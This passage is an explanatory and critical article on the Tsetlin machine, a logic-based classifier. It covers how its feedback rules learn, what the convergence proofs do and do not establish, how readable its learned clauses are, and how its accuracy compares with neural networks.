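# Ole-Christoffer Granmo's case for the Tsetlin machine as a transparent alternative to neural networks

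## Granmo's argument and how a Tsetlin machine learns

A Tsetlin machine is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, that uses IF-THEN rules in propositional logic (the logic of AND, OR and NOT). Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a professor at the University of Agder in Norway, introduced it in 2018 as an alternative to the neural network, which stores what it has learned in large numbers of numerical weights. Granmo argues, roughly, that nobody can follow how the weights produce an answer, that neural networks are expensive to train and run, and that rules learned in logic could do the same work without either drawback.

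In Science Norway's *Can a Norwegian invention revolutionise artificial intelligence?*, Granmo calls today's systems "incomprehensible because they have become so complex". The steps to an answer are spread across thousands of small pieces, and because all the pieces connect, the network becomes "a huge lump that's difficult to split up". A network that learns to recognise birds may treat trees or the colour green as part of what a bird is. In a Tsetlin machine, the small learning units work separately, so one can check whether a car has four wheels while another checks whether it has wings. Granmo admits that the method has to catch up with 20 to 30 years of other people's research.

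Granmo's case is also political. In an article from the University of Agder, Granmo calls deep learning "parrot technology" and objects that a few large companies own it. On receiving a Norwegian award for the invention, Granmo described the work, in a release that the University of Agder paid for, as a "non-commercial, green and democratic alternative". The work is no longer entirely non-commercial. Granmo is the founding director of Agder's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR) and also chairs the technical steering committee of Literal Labs, according to Literal Labs' *Professor Ole-Christoffer Granmo*. The company sells the technology, and its *Tsetlin Machines vs Neural Networks* (2025) promotes it to engineers as a replacement for neural networks on small devices. These interests are a reason to note who ran a given benchmark, though they have no bearing on whether the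 algorithm works.

A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a trained model's output afterwards. A model is interpretable by design if people can read its working parts without a separate explanation. CAIR's *Tsetlin Machine* page makes the stronger claim that both the learned model and the learning process are easy to follow. Robert Jenssen, a professor of machine learning at UiT the Arctic University of Norway, would rather improve existing neural networks. Jenssen, who does not know the Tsetlin machine well, told Science Norway that researchers can already calculate what a network gives weight to, and that building in experts' knowledge, as Jenssen's centre has done for mammograms, reduces the data a network needs.

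### From counters to rules

The smallest part of the machine is the Tsetlin automaton, a counter that the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin devised in the early 1960s. It chooses between two actions, each of which is rewarded or penalised with unknown probabilities. Its only memory is its current state, an integer from 1 to 2N. It takes the first action in states 1 to N and the second in states N+1 to 2N. A reward moves it one state away from the middle, and a penalty moves it one state towards the middle, so repeated penalties eventually make it switch actions. If N is 100, an automaton at either end of the range needs 100 more penalties than rewards before it switches.

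One counter handles a two-way choice well, but large teams of them had never worked because each counter's trial and error adds noise to the feedback the others receive. The main invention in *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) is a scheme of rewards and penalties that lets thousands of these counters cooperate.

Before any learning starts, the data must become true-or-false features, a step called Booleanisation. For images of handwritten digits, Granmo simply marked a pixel as true if its grey value exceeded 0.3. Each feature x then supplies two literals, x itself and its negation ¬x. A clause joins some of these literals with AND. For o features, every clause has 2o automata, two per feature, and each automaton decides whether to include or exclude its own literal. If I is the set of features that a clause includes as they are, and J the set that it includes in negated form, the clause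 is

C(X) = (AND of x_k for all k in I) AND (AND of ¬x_k for all k in J).

It equals 1 when every included literal is true, and 0 otherwise.

Half the clauses vote for the class and half vote against it, but a clause votes only if it matches the input. The vote sum v is the number of votes for the class minus the number against. The output is 1 if v is zero or more, and 0 if v is negative. With more than two classes, each class has its own clauses and vote sum, and the machine chooses the class with the largest sum. Granmo's first design joined the clauses with a plain OR, but he replaced this with voting to handle noisy data. The change matters for the argument about transparency because a reader now has to follow a tally over many rules.

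The overall structure resembles that of a neural network with one hidden layer, with clauses in place of neurons. Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022) think the main reason the machine has not become a go-to method is that its concepts and theory are so unlike those of the networks people already know.

### How feedback writes the rules

A Tsetlin machine trains on one labelled example at a time. When the label is 1, clauses that vote for the class can receive Type I feedback, which builds them up to match members of the class. When the label is 0, they can receive Type II feedback, which breaks false matches. For clauses that vote against the class, the two types swap places.

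Type I feedback reaches each automaton in the clause separately, with odds that depend on a setting called specificity, s:

| Situation | Literal now included | Literal now excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Clause matches, literal true | Reward with chance (s − 1)/s | Penalty with chance (s − 1)/s |
| Clause matches, literal false | Cannot occur | Reward with chance 1/s |
| Clause does not match | Penalty with chance 1/s | Reward with chance 1/s |

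Otherwise, nothing changes. When a clause matches, its true literals move strongly towards inclusion, and in every other case literals drift slowly towards exclusion. Suppose a clause matches a share p of the examples for which it receives Type I feedback. The inclusion of a literal already in the clause is strengthened by one step with probability p(s − 1)/s and weakened by one step with probability (1 − p)/s. Strengthening is more likely exactly when p is greater than 1/s. A large s therefore lets clauses grow long and match rarely, while a small s keeps them short and general.

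Type II feedback does not use these probabilities. If a clause matches an example it should reject, the feedback penalises every excluded literal that is false on that example, moving it one step towards inclusion. Once one of these literals crosses the midpoint, it joins the clause, and because it is false, the clause stops matching the example. Granmo's textbook, *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines* (2022), renames the feedback Recognize, Erase and Reject, and describes an automaton's state as a literal's place in a graded memory, from 1 (forgotten) to 10 (memorised).

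Without a further rule, most clauses might learn the most common pattern. The voting margin, T, prevents this. The machine clips v to between −T and T. Each clause then receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T on an example with label 1, and (T + v)/2T on an example with label 0. The probability is one half when v = 0 and zero when the vote is right by the full margin. At zero, the example no longer changes any clause, which leaves the remaining clauses free to learn patterns that the vote still gets wrong.

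All of this feedback tracks how often literals and labels occur together. In the talk abstract *The Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo criticizes models based on correlation for being brittle and giving no insight into causes. But the feedback table doesn't distinguish causes from correlates either, though a person reading the finished rule might be able to.

### A worked example

The 2018 paper tests the machine on an artificial problem, noisy XOR. Each example has 12 true-or-false features. The correct label is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, and the other ten features are random. Granmo then flipped 40% of the labels. He used half of the 10,000 examples for training and gave the machine 20 clauses, with s = 3.9 and T = 15. XOR is a standard difficult test because neither x1 nor x2 alone carries any information about the label, and logistic regression did no better than guessing. The Tsetlin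 machine averaged 99.3% accuracy on test examples with clean labels.

Granmo prints four of the learned clauses:

| Vote | Clause |
|---|---|
| For | ¬x1 ∧ x2 |
| Against | ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 |
| For | x1 ∧ ¬x2 |
| Against | x1 ∧ x2 |

If only these four clauses are counted, an input with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 matches only the clause ¬x1 ∧ x2. So v = 1 − 0 = 1, and the output is 1, which is correct. The ten random features do not affect the result.

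Suppose the same input comes up in training with its correct label, 1. Each clause receives feedback with probability (15 − 1)/30 = 14/30, or about 0.47. If the matching clause receives it, the automaton that includes ¬x1 earns a reward with probability (3.9 − 1)/3.9, or about 0.74. So that automaton moves one step deeper into "include" about 35% of the time.

The label is wrong four times in ten. When it is, the clause ¬x1 ∧ x2 has a 16/30 chance of receiving Type II feedback. The clause excludes 12 literals that are false on this input: x1, ¬x2, and one from each of the ten random features. The feedback moves all 12 a step towards inclusion, even though the clause was right.

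The rule about 1/s shows why the clause usually survives this. With 40% of labels flipped, ¬x1 ∧ x2 matches 30% of the examples labelled 1. Any pair involving a random feature, such as x2 ∧ x7, matches 25%, and the wrong pair x1 ∧ x2 matches 20%. At s = 3.9 the threshold is 1/3.9, or 25.6%, and the two correct pairs are the only pairs that exceed it. Adding a random literal to a correct pair lowers its match rate to 15%. Single literals match 50%, well above the threshold, but they also match many examples labelled 0, so Type II feedback keeps adding literals to them. By this calculation, s should lie between about 3.3 and 4. The calculation is rough, since it leaves out Type II feedback and the effect of T, but the range includes the 3.9 that Granmo found by plotting average accuracy over 100 runs for each value of s.

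### Does learning always find the right rules?

Besides success on a toy problem, Granmo claims in the 2018 paper that learning has no local optima, only global ones, and that the machine finds the most accurate formula "with probability arbitrarily close to unity". A local optimum is a state that no small change improves, although a better state exists elsewhere. If the claim held in general, it would be a serious advantage.

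The argument uses game theory. Each automaton is a player, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Granmo's first theorem is that every clause of the correct formula is an equilibrium as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, and the second is that no other clause is. Granmo then argues that the whole machine must converge because automata find equilibria and the clauses' games barely interact, but calls this step "a sketch for a proof".

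Earlier steps of the sketch also have gaps. When some labels are wrong, Type II feedback makes excluding a literal less rewarding than it should be, and Granmo proposes raising s to correct this. With correct labels, his formula for the average payoff of excluding a literal simplifies to 1/(2s) − θ, where θ is the share of examples that belong to the class and on which the clause and the literal are both true. In the version with wrong labels, s still appears only in the term 1/(2s), so raising it lowers the payoff and seems to make the problem worse. The sketch also needs the vote sum to reach T or −T on every example, so that feedback stops. This cannot happen in the noisy XOR experiment, where at most ten of the 20 clauses vote for a class and T is 15, so the chance of feedback never falls below one in six. The worst of the 100 runs finished at 91.6%, although a finite run does not refute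 a claim about the long run.

Granmo's group has since tried to replace the sketch with proofs, one logical operator at a time. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* (2020) covered the case of a single feature. In *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (2021), Jiao, Zhang and colleagues proved that two clauses are enough to learn XOR from clean data. Jiao, Zhang and Granmo covered the two remaining operators in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR* (2021). The fullest treatment is *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions* (2026), a paper by Zhang, Jiao and Granmo at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

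Convergence there means that the automata reach states that no further example changes. "Almost surely" means with probability one, and every positive result allows infinite training time. Zhang and colleagues prove the following for a machine with m clauses.

| Training data | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AND, clean | Every clause settles on x1 ∧ x2 | Feedback never switches off |
| OR, clean | Settles on correct votes | T at most m/2 |
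| AND plus irrelevant features | Settles on correct votes | T at most m |
| OR or XOR plus irrelevant features | Settles on correct votes | T at most m/2 |
| One pattern of k bits, clean | Every clause settles on the pattern | Feedback never switches off |
| One pattern of k bits plus irrelevant features | Settles on correct votes | T at most m |
| Several patterns of k bits, with or without irrelevant features | Settles on correct votes | T at most m/e, where e counts clusters of patterns |
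| AND, OR or XOR with some wrong labels | Never settles | No value of T helps |

The proof for AND is a long case check. It fixes the automata of one feature, works through 128 situations for the other, and finds a single combination in which every update reinforces the current choice. Such a list would grow too quickly for longer patterns, so the proof for those sorts clauses into exact, partial and failed matches, and shows that only an exact match is stable.

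The machine needs the voting margin T to learn OR, because three different inputs belong to the class and feedback on each one draws clauses away from the others. Feedback has to stop once T clauses cover each input. In an experiment with seven clauses, the machine stopped changing within a few passes through the data at T = 3. At T = 4, just above the bound, it kept changing but still covered all three inputs.

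The bound for several longer patterns needs a stricter definition of a cluster than the paper gives. The paper defines a cluster as a group of patterns that share a 1 in some position, reasoning that one clause can cover the group. For example, suppose that with three features, 110 and 101 are in the class and 111 and 100 are outside it. The two patterns in the class share x1, so e = 1 and the bound permits T = m. But x1 is the only literal true of both, and a clause with x1 alone also matches 111 and 100. The theorem holds if a cluster means patterns that one clause can cover without a false match.

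The result on wrong labels undermines the 2018 claim the most. If the same input is sometimes labelled 1 and sometimes 0, Type I feedback keeps building the clause and Type II feedback keeps taking it apart. The 2018 theorem allowed any error rate below one half, but Zhang and colleagues show that even infrequent errors prevent the machine from settling if they continue. The machine may well still spend nearly all its time at or near the right answer, but they say this has yet to be formally proved.

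The theorems therefore don't cover Noisy XOR, the best-known demonstration, for two reasons: 40% of its labels are wrong, and its T is above the bound. The machine still learned XOR in 99% of 200 runs when Zhang and colleagues reran the 2018 settings. In a harder version with 18 irrelevant features and 10% wrong labels, it reached 100% accuracy from 5,000 examples, out of about a million possible inputs. The theorems do not predict this, because they set no limit on training time or on the number of examples.

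The claim of "only global optima" has now been proved for small logical patterns with consistent labels and a suitable T, but not for most of the data people have. The proof shows that the Tsetlin machine can learn these patterns too, which is not an advantage over other methods in that setting. As the authors point out, many elegant algorithms for learning ANDs and ORs already exist.

A Tsetlin machine can still hold odd rules after it has settled. In one experiment with five clauses, T = 2 and one irrelevant feature x3, the machine learned AND as two copies of x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 and two of x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3. The votes are right for every input because one version covers x3 = 1 and the other covers x3 = 0, but anyone who read just one of those clauses would conclude that x3 matters.

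## How readable the learned rules are

In the last example, only someone who read all the clauses could tell that x3 made no difference. So it matters whether "transparent" means that a person can read each clause, trace one decision to the clauses that voted on it, or understand how the whole model behaves.

The design is strongest at letting people trace how the machine reached an answer. The vote sum is a count, so a list of the clauses that matched an input and how each one voted accounts for the answer exactly. Each clause is a list of conditions joined by AND, but the design doesn't limit the list's length. It also doesn't ensure that anyone can understand the whole model, because that depends on how many clauses there are and how they overlap.

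### From two rules to 20,000

*torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) presents software that prints the rules a Tsetlin machine learns. On noisy XOR, the first two are IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1 and IF x1 AND NOT x0 THEN 1, with features numbered from 0. Few machine-learning models are this easy to read. But "THEN 1" means only that the rule votes for 1, and other rules could outvote it.

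Real models are much larger. Granmo's 2018 model for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, used 40,000 clauses. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel needs two automata per clause, which makes about 63 million automata. The film-review benchmark that Thambawita and colleagues ran uses 10,000 clauses for each of two classes, over 5,000 features that record whether a word or two-word phrase occurs. Reading all 20,000 clauses at ten seconds each would take more than 55 hours. Models for small datasets can be large too. Thambawita and colleagues used 1,600 clauses for a dataset of 569 breast tumours.

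A trace can also be long. The film-review model has a voting margin T of 8,000 votes. Its clauses are weighted, so one clause can cast many votes, but the trace for a single classification could still list hundreds of clauses or more.

Text poses a further problem because most literals are negated. In *Drop Clause*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the machine that randomly switches off clauses during training. This version correctly classified "A waste of fearless purity in the acting craft" as negative. The most common literals in its matching clauses included NOT witty, NOT graceful and NOT honest, so the clauses mostly recorded the absence of praise. An ordinary Tsetlin machine misclassified the line, and the researchers say the literals in its clauses "do not make sense". They chose this line because the two machines disagreed about it.

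In *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025), Halenka, Granmo and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting clauses by hand becomes "intractable" once a model has hundreds or thousands of them.

### Making clauses shorter and fewer

One remedy is to limit how many literals a clause can hold, as Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues did in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (2023). Their change affects only Type I feedback. When a clause exceeds the limit, the machine treats it as though it did not match, which gradually removes literals until the clause is short enough. Type II feedback can still add literals, so a clause can sometimes exceed the limit.

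The table gives accuracy, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets. Each run was scored at its best point, and the accuracy shown is the lowest of five runs.

| Task | No limit | Most accurate limit | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news (BBC Sports) | 94.1% (44.1) | 8: 99.1% (1.9) | 98.7% (1.6) |
| Types of question (TREC) | 85.8% (96.2) | 32: 93.2% (1.1) | 91.8% (1.1) |
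| Film reviews (IMDb) | 84.2% (27.0) | 64: 87.7% (4.1) | 81.6% (1.1) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.3% (47.7) | 16: 98.4% (10.8) | 92.1% (1.0) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.3% (40.3) | 16: 99.3% (13.4) | 40.9% (18.6) |
| Animals or vehicles (CIFAR-2) | 94.2% (60.4) | 64: 94.2% (34.1) | 69.8% (30.8) |
| Winner of a Hex board game | 81.4% (13.8) | 64: 82.2% (10.2) | 67.6% (2.7) |

For text, short clauses don't reduce accuracy and often improve it. For images and Hex, very short ones reduce it a lot. In the convolutional machine, which tries its clauses on every small patch of an image, a tight limit can even make clauses longer. Under a limit of one literal, its clauses averaged 18.6, because they never became accurate and Type II feedback kept adding literals.

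In the text results, clauses average 1.1 literals, so most test only whether one word is present or absent. Such a model is easy to read, but it rarely uses AND and works largely like a points system, which cannot express XOR. If every clause has one literal, the vote sum has the form f(x1) + g(x2). To express XOR, the sum must be zero or more at (0,1) and (1,0), and negative at (0,0) and (1,1). But the two values in each pair add up to the same total, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which cannot be both negative and not negative.

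Using fewer clauses also makes each one shorter. On MNIST, with no limit on clause length, going from 8,000 clauses to 250 cut the average clause from 47.7 literals to 4.0 and lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 97.0%. For someone who wants to read the rules, that is worth the lost accuracy, although at least 1,000 literals remain.

Weights also reduce the number of clauses, since one clause of weight 5 can replace five identical clauses. Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, cite earlier work in which weights cut the number of clauses by a factor of up to 50 without loss of accuracy. Those weights could be fractions, which bring back some of the arithmetic that Granmo objects to in neural networks. Whole-number weights, the subject of *Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*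 (2020), only count identical clauses, so they add little difficulty for a reader. But the film-review model already uses weights and still has 20,000 clauses.

### Scores in place of rules

If there are too many clauses to read, software can count what is in them. Blakely and Granmo define a global score for each literal:

g = (clauses voting for the class that include the literal) / (all clauses).

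Their local score explains a single prediction. A literal's score is the number of clauses that include it, match the input and vote for the predicted class. For a feature made of several true-or-false parts, they add up the scores of its parts. In a model of Californian house prices, median income and latitude had the highest local scores for an expensive neighbourhood near Berkeley.

*A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counted how often features appeared in the clauses of a recommendation model with 400 classes. One feature, a shop section called "Collaborations", appeared in 331 of the clauses that vote for a class. The count is useful, but it doesn't show what the feature has to be combined with.

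A score is exact in the sense that it is computed directly from the clauses, without a second model to approximate them. But it is a summary, and it can lose the rule altogether. In the earlier XOR example, the two clauses that vote for the class are ¬x1 ∧ x2 and x1 ∧ ¬x2, so each of the four literals scores 1/4. If the votes are swapped, so that x1 ∧ x2 and ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 vote for the class instead, each literal still scores 1/4, even though the two machines give opposite answers on every input. The local score loses less because it leaves out clauses that do not match the input, but it also doesn't show which conditions had to hold together.

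Blakely and Granmo checked their global scores against SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. On the breast-tumour data, the two largely agreed about the ten most important features. However, they ran SHAP on a different model, XGBoost (a large collection of decision trees). The agreement therefore suggests that both models rely on similar features, but it doesn't test whether the scores describe the Tsetlin machine faithfully.

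Halenka and colleagues applied SHAP to Tsetlin machines as one of 23 ways to rank features. They removed or replaced the top-ranked features, trained new machines and measured the change in accuracy. The chi-squared test was among the best performers, even though it only compares features with labels and never uses the model. A ranking can evidently pick out useful features without revealing anything about the rules a machine learned.

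### A rule is only as clear as its features

The rules are readable only if their literals mean something. For measurements, Booleanisation usually keeps the meaning. Blakely and Granmo turn a number into a row of threshold tests, so with thresholds from 1 to 10 the value 5.5 becomes 1111100000. A clause that includes "at least 3" and NOT "at least 7" then describes a readable range. The *torchtsetlin* software can also print feature names in the rules, such as "worst_perimeter>=105.9" rather than "x37". Someone still has to choose the thresholds before training, and the machine cannot learn a cut-off that isn't among them.

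Other inputs have little meaning for the rules to preserve. Blakely and Granmo also trained a machine on credit-card fraud data in which nearly all the feature names were hidden for confidentiality, and they concede that they could not interpret those features meaningfully. Individual pixels also mean little, but they make sense together as a picture. In the 2018 paper, Granmo shows a clause for the digit 1 as a small grid with 1s down the middle and asterisks where either value is allowed. For larger images, Sharma and colleagues admit that clauses with many pixels can be hard for people to interpret.

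### Tracing a layered clause

The Graph Tsetlin machine (GraphTM) is meant to use fewer clauses by letting them build on one another. Its input is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the simplest example in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026), the task is to decide whether a five-letter sequence contains three As in a row. Each letter is a node, with edges to the letters beside it.

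The machine has four clauses, numbered 0 to 3, and each has two layers. The lower layer tests a node's own letter. If the letter matches, the node sends its neighbours a message with the clause's number. The upper layer then tests which messages the node has received and from which side. A clause matches the sequence if at least one node passes both tests.

To read clause 2, a person has to trace each message back to the letter test that sent it. The lower layer of clause 0 is ¬A, and the lower layers of clauses 2 and 3 are both A.

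| Literal in clause 2 | What it means for the letters |
|---|---|
| A | This letter is A |
| Message 2 from the left | The letter to the left is A |
| Message 3 from the left | The letter to the left is A |
| NOT message 0 from the left | No letter other than A is to the left |
| NOT message 0 from the right | No letter other than A is to the right |

In BAAAE, all five conditions hold at the middle A. Clause 2 adds −5 to the total for "no" and 6 to the total for "yes". No other clause matches, so the answer is yes, which is correct.

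The trace works, but it is easy to get wrong. The paper's own version drops the last NOT, which moves the match from the second A to the third but doesn't change the answer. Tracing clause 1 shows that it can never match, because it requires the letter to the right to be both A and not A.

Clause 2 also behaves oddly at the end of a sequence. There is no letter to the right, so by the paper's rules the last condition holds automatically. The clause should therefore match BBBAA, which has only two As. Clause 0 matches there too, and the totals are −2 for "no" and 3 for "yes", which is the wrong answer. Since Granmo and colleagues report 100% accuracy on test sequences, either the test included no such sequence or the printed rules leave something out. Being able to find such a problem by hand is a benefit of readable rules, at least when there are only four.

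A reader of GraphTM's clauses must also decode the literals. GraphTM stores every property and message as a pattern of bits in a long string, called a hypervector, and the literals in a clause are these bits. In one illustration with eight-bit strings, a message from the left sets bits 4 and 5, and the same message from the right sets bits 5 and 6. If a clause included only bit 5, neither the clause nor a person reading it could distinguish left from right. Longer strings make such overlaps rarer. In a version of XOR with many possible values, 2,000 clauses did worse than 1,000 even with the longest messages tried, and Granmo and colleagues suggest that overlapping messages may be the reason.

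### Tests with people

There is little evidence on whether people can use the rules a Tsetlin machine learns. Abeyrathna and colleagues report one check, on a machine that grouped unlabelled images of the digits 0 and 1. A human looked at each clause drawn as a picture and judged whether it was recognisable. With clause length limits ranging from 400 literals to none, they judged 85% to 89% of the clauses that vote for a group recognisable, but only 32% to 39% of those that vote against one. The differences between limits were mostly within the variation between runs. Recognising a digit is also much easier than predicting what a model will do or noticing that it is wrong.

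A small study of another kind of rule was more encouraging. *RuleMatrix* (2018) tested a visual display of rules that explain a separate classifier. Nine participants completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and got most of them right.

The most worrying result comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, 1,250 of them in the first. None of the models were Tsetlin machines. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its workings or did not.

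People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake, for instance on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the workings were less able to notice and correct it. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload. If a handful of numbers can overload people, a list of several hundred matching clauses might too, but an experiment on linear models can't show whether it does.

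## Accuracy and energy use compared with neural networks

Granmo argues that a Tsetlin machine can match the accuracy of neural networks while using far less energy. Its readable rules might be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate. In the 2018 paper, he compared the machine with a small neural network on four tasks. The table gives average accuracy on test examples.

| Task | Tsetlin machine | Small neural network |
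|---|---|---|
| Iris species, from measurements written as bits | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits, written as bits | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| Best attack in a simplified board game | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Noisy XOR | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Granmo compared the Tsetlin machine with weak versions of other methods, tuned with "relatively light" searches. The effects appear in the digits results, where the neural network scored lower than logistic regression, a much simpler method that reached 94.0%. A support vector machine, a standard method that usually does well on digits, got every training example right but only 50.5% of the test examples, which suggests poor settings.

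The data also suited the Tsetlin machine. Granmo converted the Iris measurements into a single sequence of 16 bits, so every method had to work out which bits belonged to which measurement. The Tsetlin machine requires binary input, but a neural network could have used the original measurements. On the board game, the two were equally accurate, and the Tsetlin machine needed 10,000 clauses to match the neural network.

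MNIST was a harder test. The Tsetlin machine scored 98.2%, against 98.6% for a plain two-layer network and 99.79% for the best result then known. Granmo's main comparison left out networks that relied on extras such as distorted copies of the images. The Tsetlin machine was also at a disadvantage, because it was given only black and white pixels while the published networks used the original greyscale images. Still, it made more than eight times as many errors as the best system.

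### Images since 2018

More recently, Thambawita and colleagues reran ten published Tsetlin experiments with the original settings. Their convolutional machine scored 99.11% on MNIST, on which neural networks had left little room for improvement by 2018. It scored 90.06% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Neural networks have scored above 96% on that set for years.

Recording accuracy at the end of training, rather than at its best point, exposed some instability in older Tsetlin software. One program reached 97.5% on MNIST and then fell to 10.49%, about the rate of guessing. Other programs stayed near 98% on the same data, so the fault probably lies in that program rather than the method.

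Colour photographs are much harder to classify. The usual test is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. GraphTM, the version that passes messages between the nodes of a graph, scored 70.28% on it, against 66.42% for the earlier convolutional machine. Message passing played no part in the gain, because Granmo and colleagues cut each photograph into patches and left them unconnected. They attribute the gain to GraphTM receiving two true-or-false versions of each photograph, while the convolutional machine received only one. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where GraphTM had a single version of each image, it did slightly worse than the convolutional machine.

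The best results on photographs come from teams of machines. Granmo (2023), in *TMComposites*, trained several convolutional machines separately, each on a different Booleanisation of the same images. One might see which pixels are brighter than their surroundings, and another might see levels of colour. To classify an image, the composite divides each machine's vote sums by that machine's range, meaning the gap between the largest and smallest vote sums it gives across all the images. It adds up the results and picks the class with the highest total:

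total for class i = sum over machines t of (vote sum of t for class i) / (range of t).

Suppose machine A has a range of 400 and gives "cat" 40 votes and "dog" 60. Machine B has a range of 2,000 and gives "cat" 900 and "dog" 300. Dividing each machine's votes by its range and adding the results gives 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 for "cat" and 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 for "dog". The composite outputs "cat" because B's margin for "cat" is 0.30, while A's margin for "dog" is only 0.05. Without the division, machines with a large voting margin T would outweigh the others.

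On CIFAR-10, four Tsetlin machines scored between 57.0% and 63.5% individually and 75.1% together. A similar combination reached 93.0% on Fashion-MNIST. Combining machines works only if a machine's large vote sums are more reliable than its small ones. Granmo checked this on CIFAR-100 by ranking the test images according to their highest vote sum. Accuracy rose with the vote sum and reached 100% for the images with the highest sums.

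Vote sums can rank answers well but still be poor estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. In *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) converted vote sums to probabilities and found an average error of about nine percentage points on film reviews. They cut this to 1.4 points by replacing the voting-margin rule with a loss function, the numerical measure of error that neural networks train on. Accuracy on the reviews rose from 85.52% to 88.61%. The drawback is that the clauses now have fractional weights, which the machine adjusts much as a neural network does.

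The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy found for a Tsetlin machine composite is 82.8%, reported in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo, 2024). That composite used 22 machines of 64,000 clauses each, or about 1.4 million clauses in all. With 2,000 clauses per machine, accuracy was 79.5%, so using 32 times as many clauses raised it by 3.3 percentage points. Doubling from 32,000 to 64,000 clauses per machine added only 0.1 points.

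For comparison, they cite 99.9% accuracy for a neural network, the Vision Transformer, though its designers reported 99.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because that network first learned from a huge collection of other images. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone also exceed 95%, while the composite gets about one photograph in six wrong.

### Text, with help from language models

A Tsetlin machine given only the words in a text can learn that "film" and "movie" mean the same thing only from its training examples. On IMDb film reviews, Thambawita and colleagues reached 88.29% accuracy with a Tsetlin machine. BERT, a 2018 neural language model trained on a large body of text before being adapted to such tasks, reaches 93.46%.

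Two papers from 2026 narrow the gap by using knowledge from neural language models. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive due to plot", and had it write 200 short examples of each. A first Tsetlin machine, which could not use negated literals, learned the typical words for each reason. It then added those words to real texts, and an ordinary Tsetlin machine trained on the result. GPT-4o is not used after training.

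*Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, takes a different approach. BERT sorted news articles into 200 groups with similar meanings, and a Tsetlin machine learned the typical words of each group. BERT then assigned each text in the final task to a group, and that group's words were added to the text. If BERT also has to do this for every new text, the finished system still depends on a black box and uses the energy needed to run it.

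| Task | Tsetlin machine alone | With GPT-4o's examples | With BERT's groups | BERT's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics (AG News) | 88.34% | 93.10% | 94.80% | 95.71% |
| News, 52 topics (R52) | 84.62% | 94.45% | 95.27% | 94.32% |
| *New York Times* topics | 88.50% | not tested | 93.72% | 94.82% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.62% | 92.10% | not tested | 93.46% |
| Single phrases from reviews (SST-2) | 75.61% | 85.24% | not tested | 94.00% |

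On news topics, the borrowed knowledge nearly closes the Tsetlin machine's accuracy gap with neural networks, and on R52 it puts the machine ahead. On single phrases, the machine is still almost nine points behind, probably because the way words combine matters more for tone than for topic.

Small differences in the table mean little. Gao and colleagues took the scores for BERT and the unaided Tsetlin machine from earlier papers. The 90.62% they report for film reviews is about two points above what Thambawita and Shende measured. In the BERT-groups paper, the reported spread between runs is the same for all five datasets, which is hard to believe if the team measured each one separately. Without a language model, Shende and colleagues reached 90.38% on AG News.

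The added words also make the rules harder to trust as explanations. One review reads "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", and the GPT-4o version classified it correctly using a clause containing "plot" and "twist", neither of which is in the review. In another example, the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gained the words "immune" and "suppression", and the machine classified it as immune evasion. Gao and colleagues count this as a success. The classification may match the dataset's label, but a reader who saw only the clause would not know that the sentence was negated.

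Beyond classification, researchers have used clauses to represent the meanings of words. For "car", one clause might be "driver AND road". In *Scalable Multi-phase Word Embedding Using Conjunctive Propositional Clauses*, Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier method took over nine and a half hours to learn 100 words, and had to start again if the list changed. At that rate, 10,000 words would take about 40 days. Their method learns each word separately and stores the result for reuse.

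Literal Labs also describes a relational Tsetlin machine, whose rules can refer to relations between things, that raised accuracy on one question-answering task from 94.83% to 99.48%. GraphTM can track which earlier action an instruction refers to, and it beat other reinforcement-learning methods by up to 20.6 points. These tasks are narrow, and none of these systems writes text as a chatbot does.

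### Messy data or too much expressive power?

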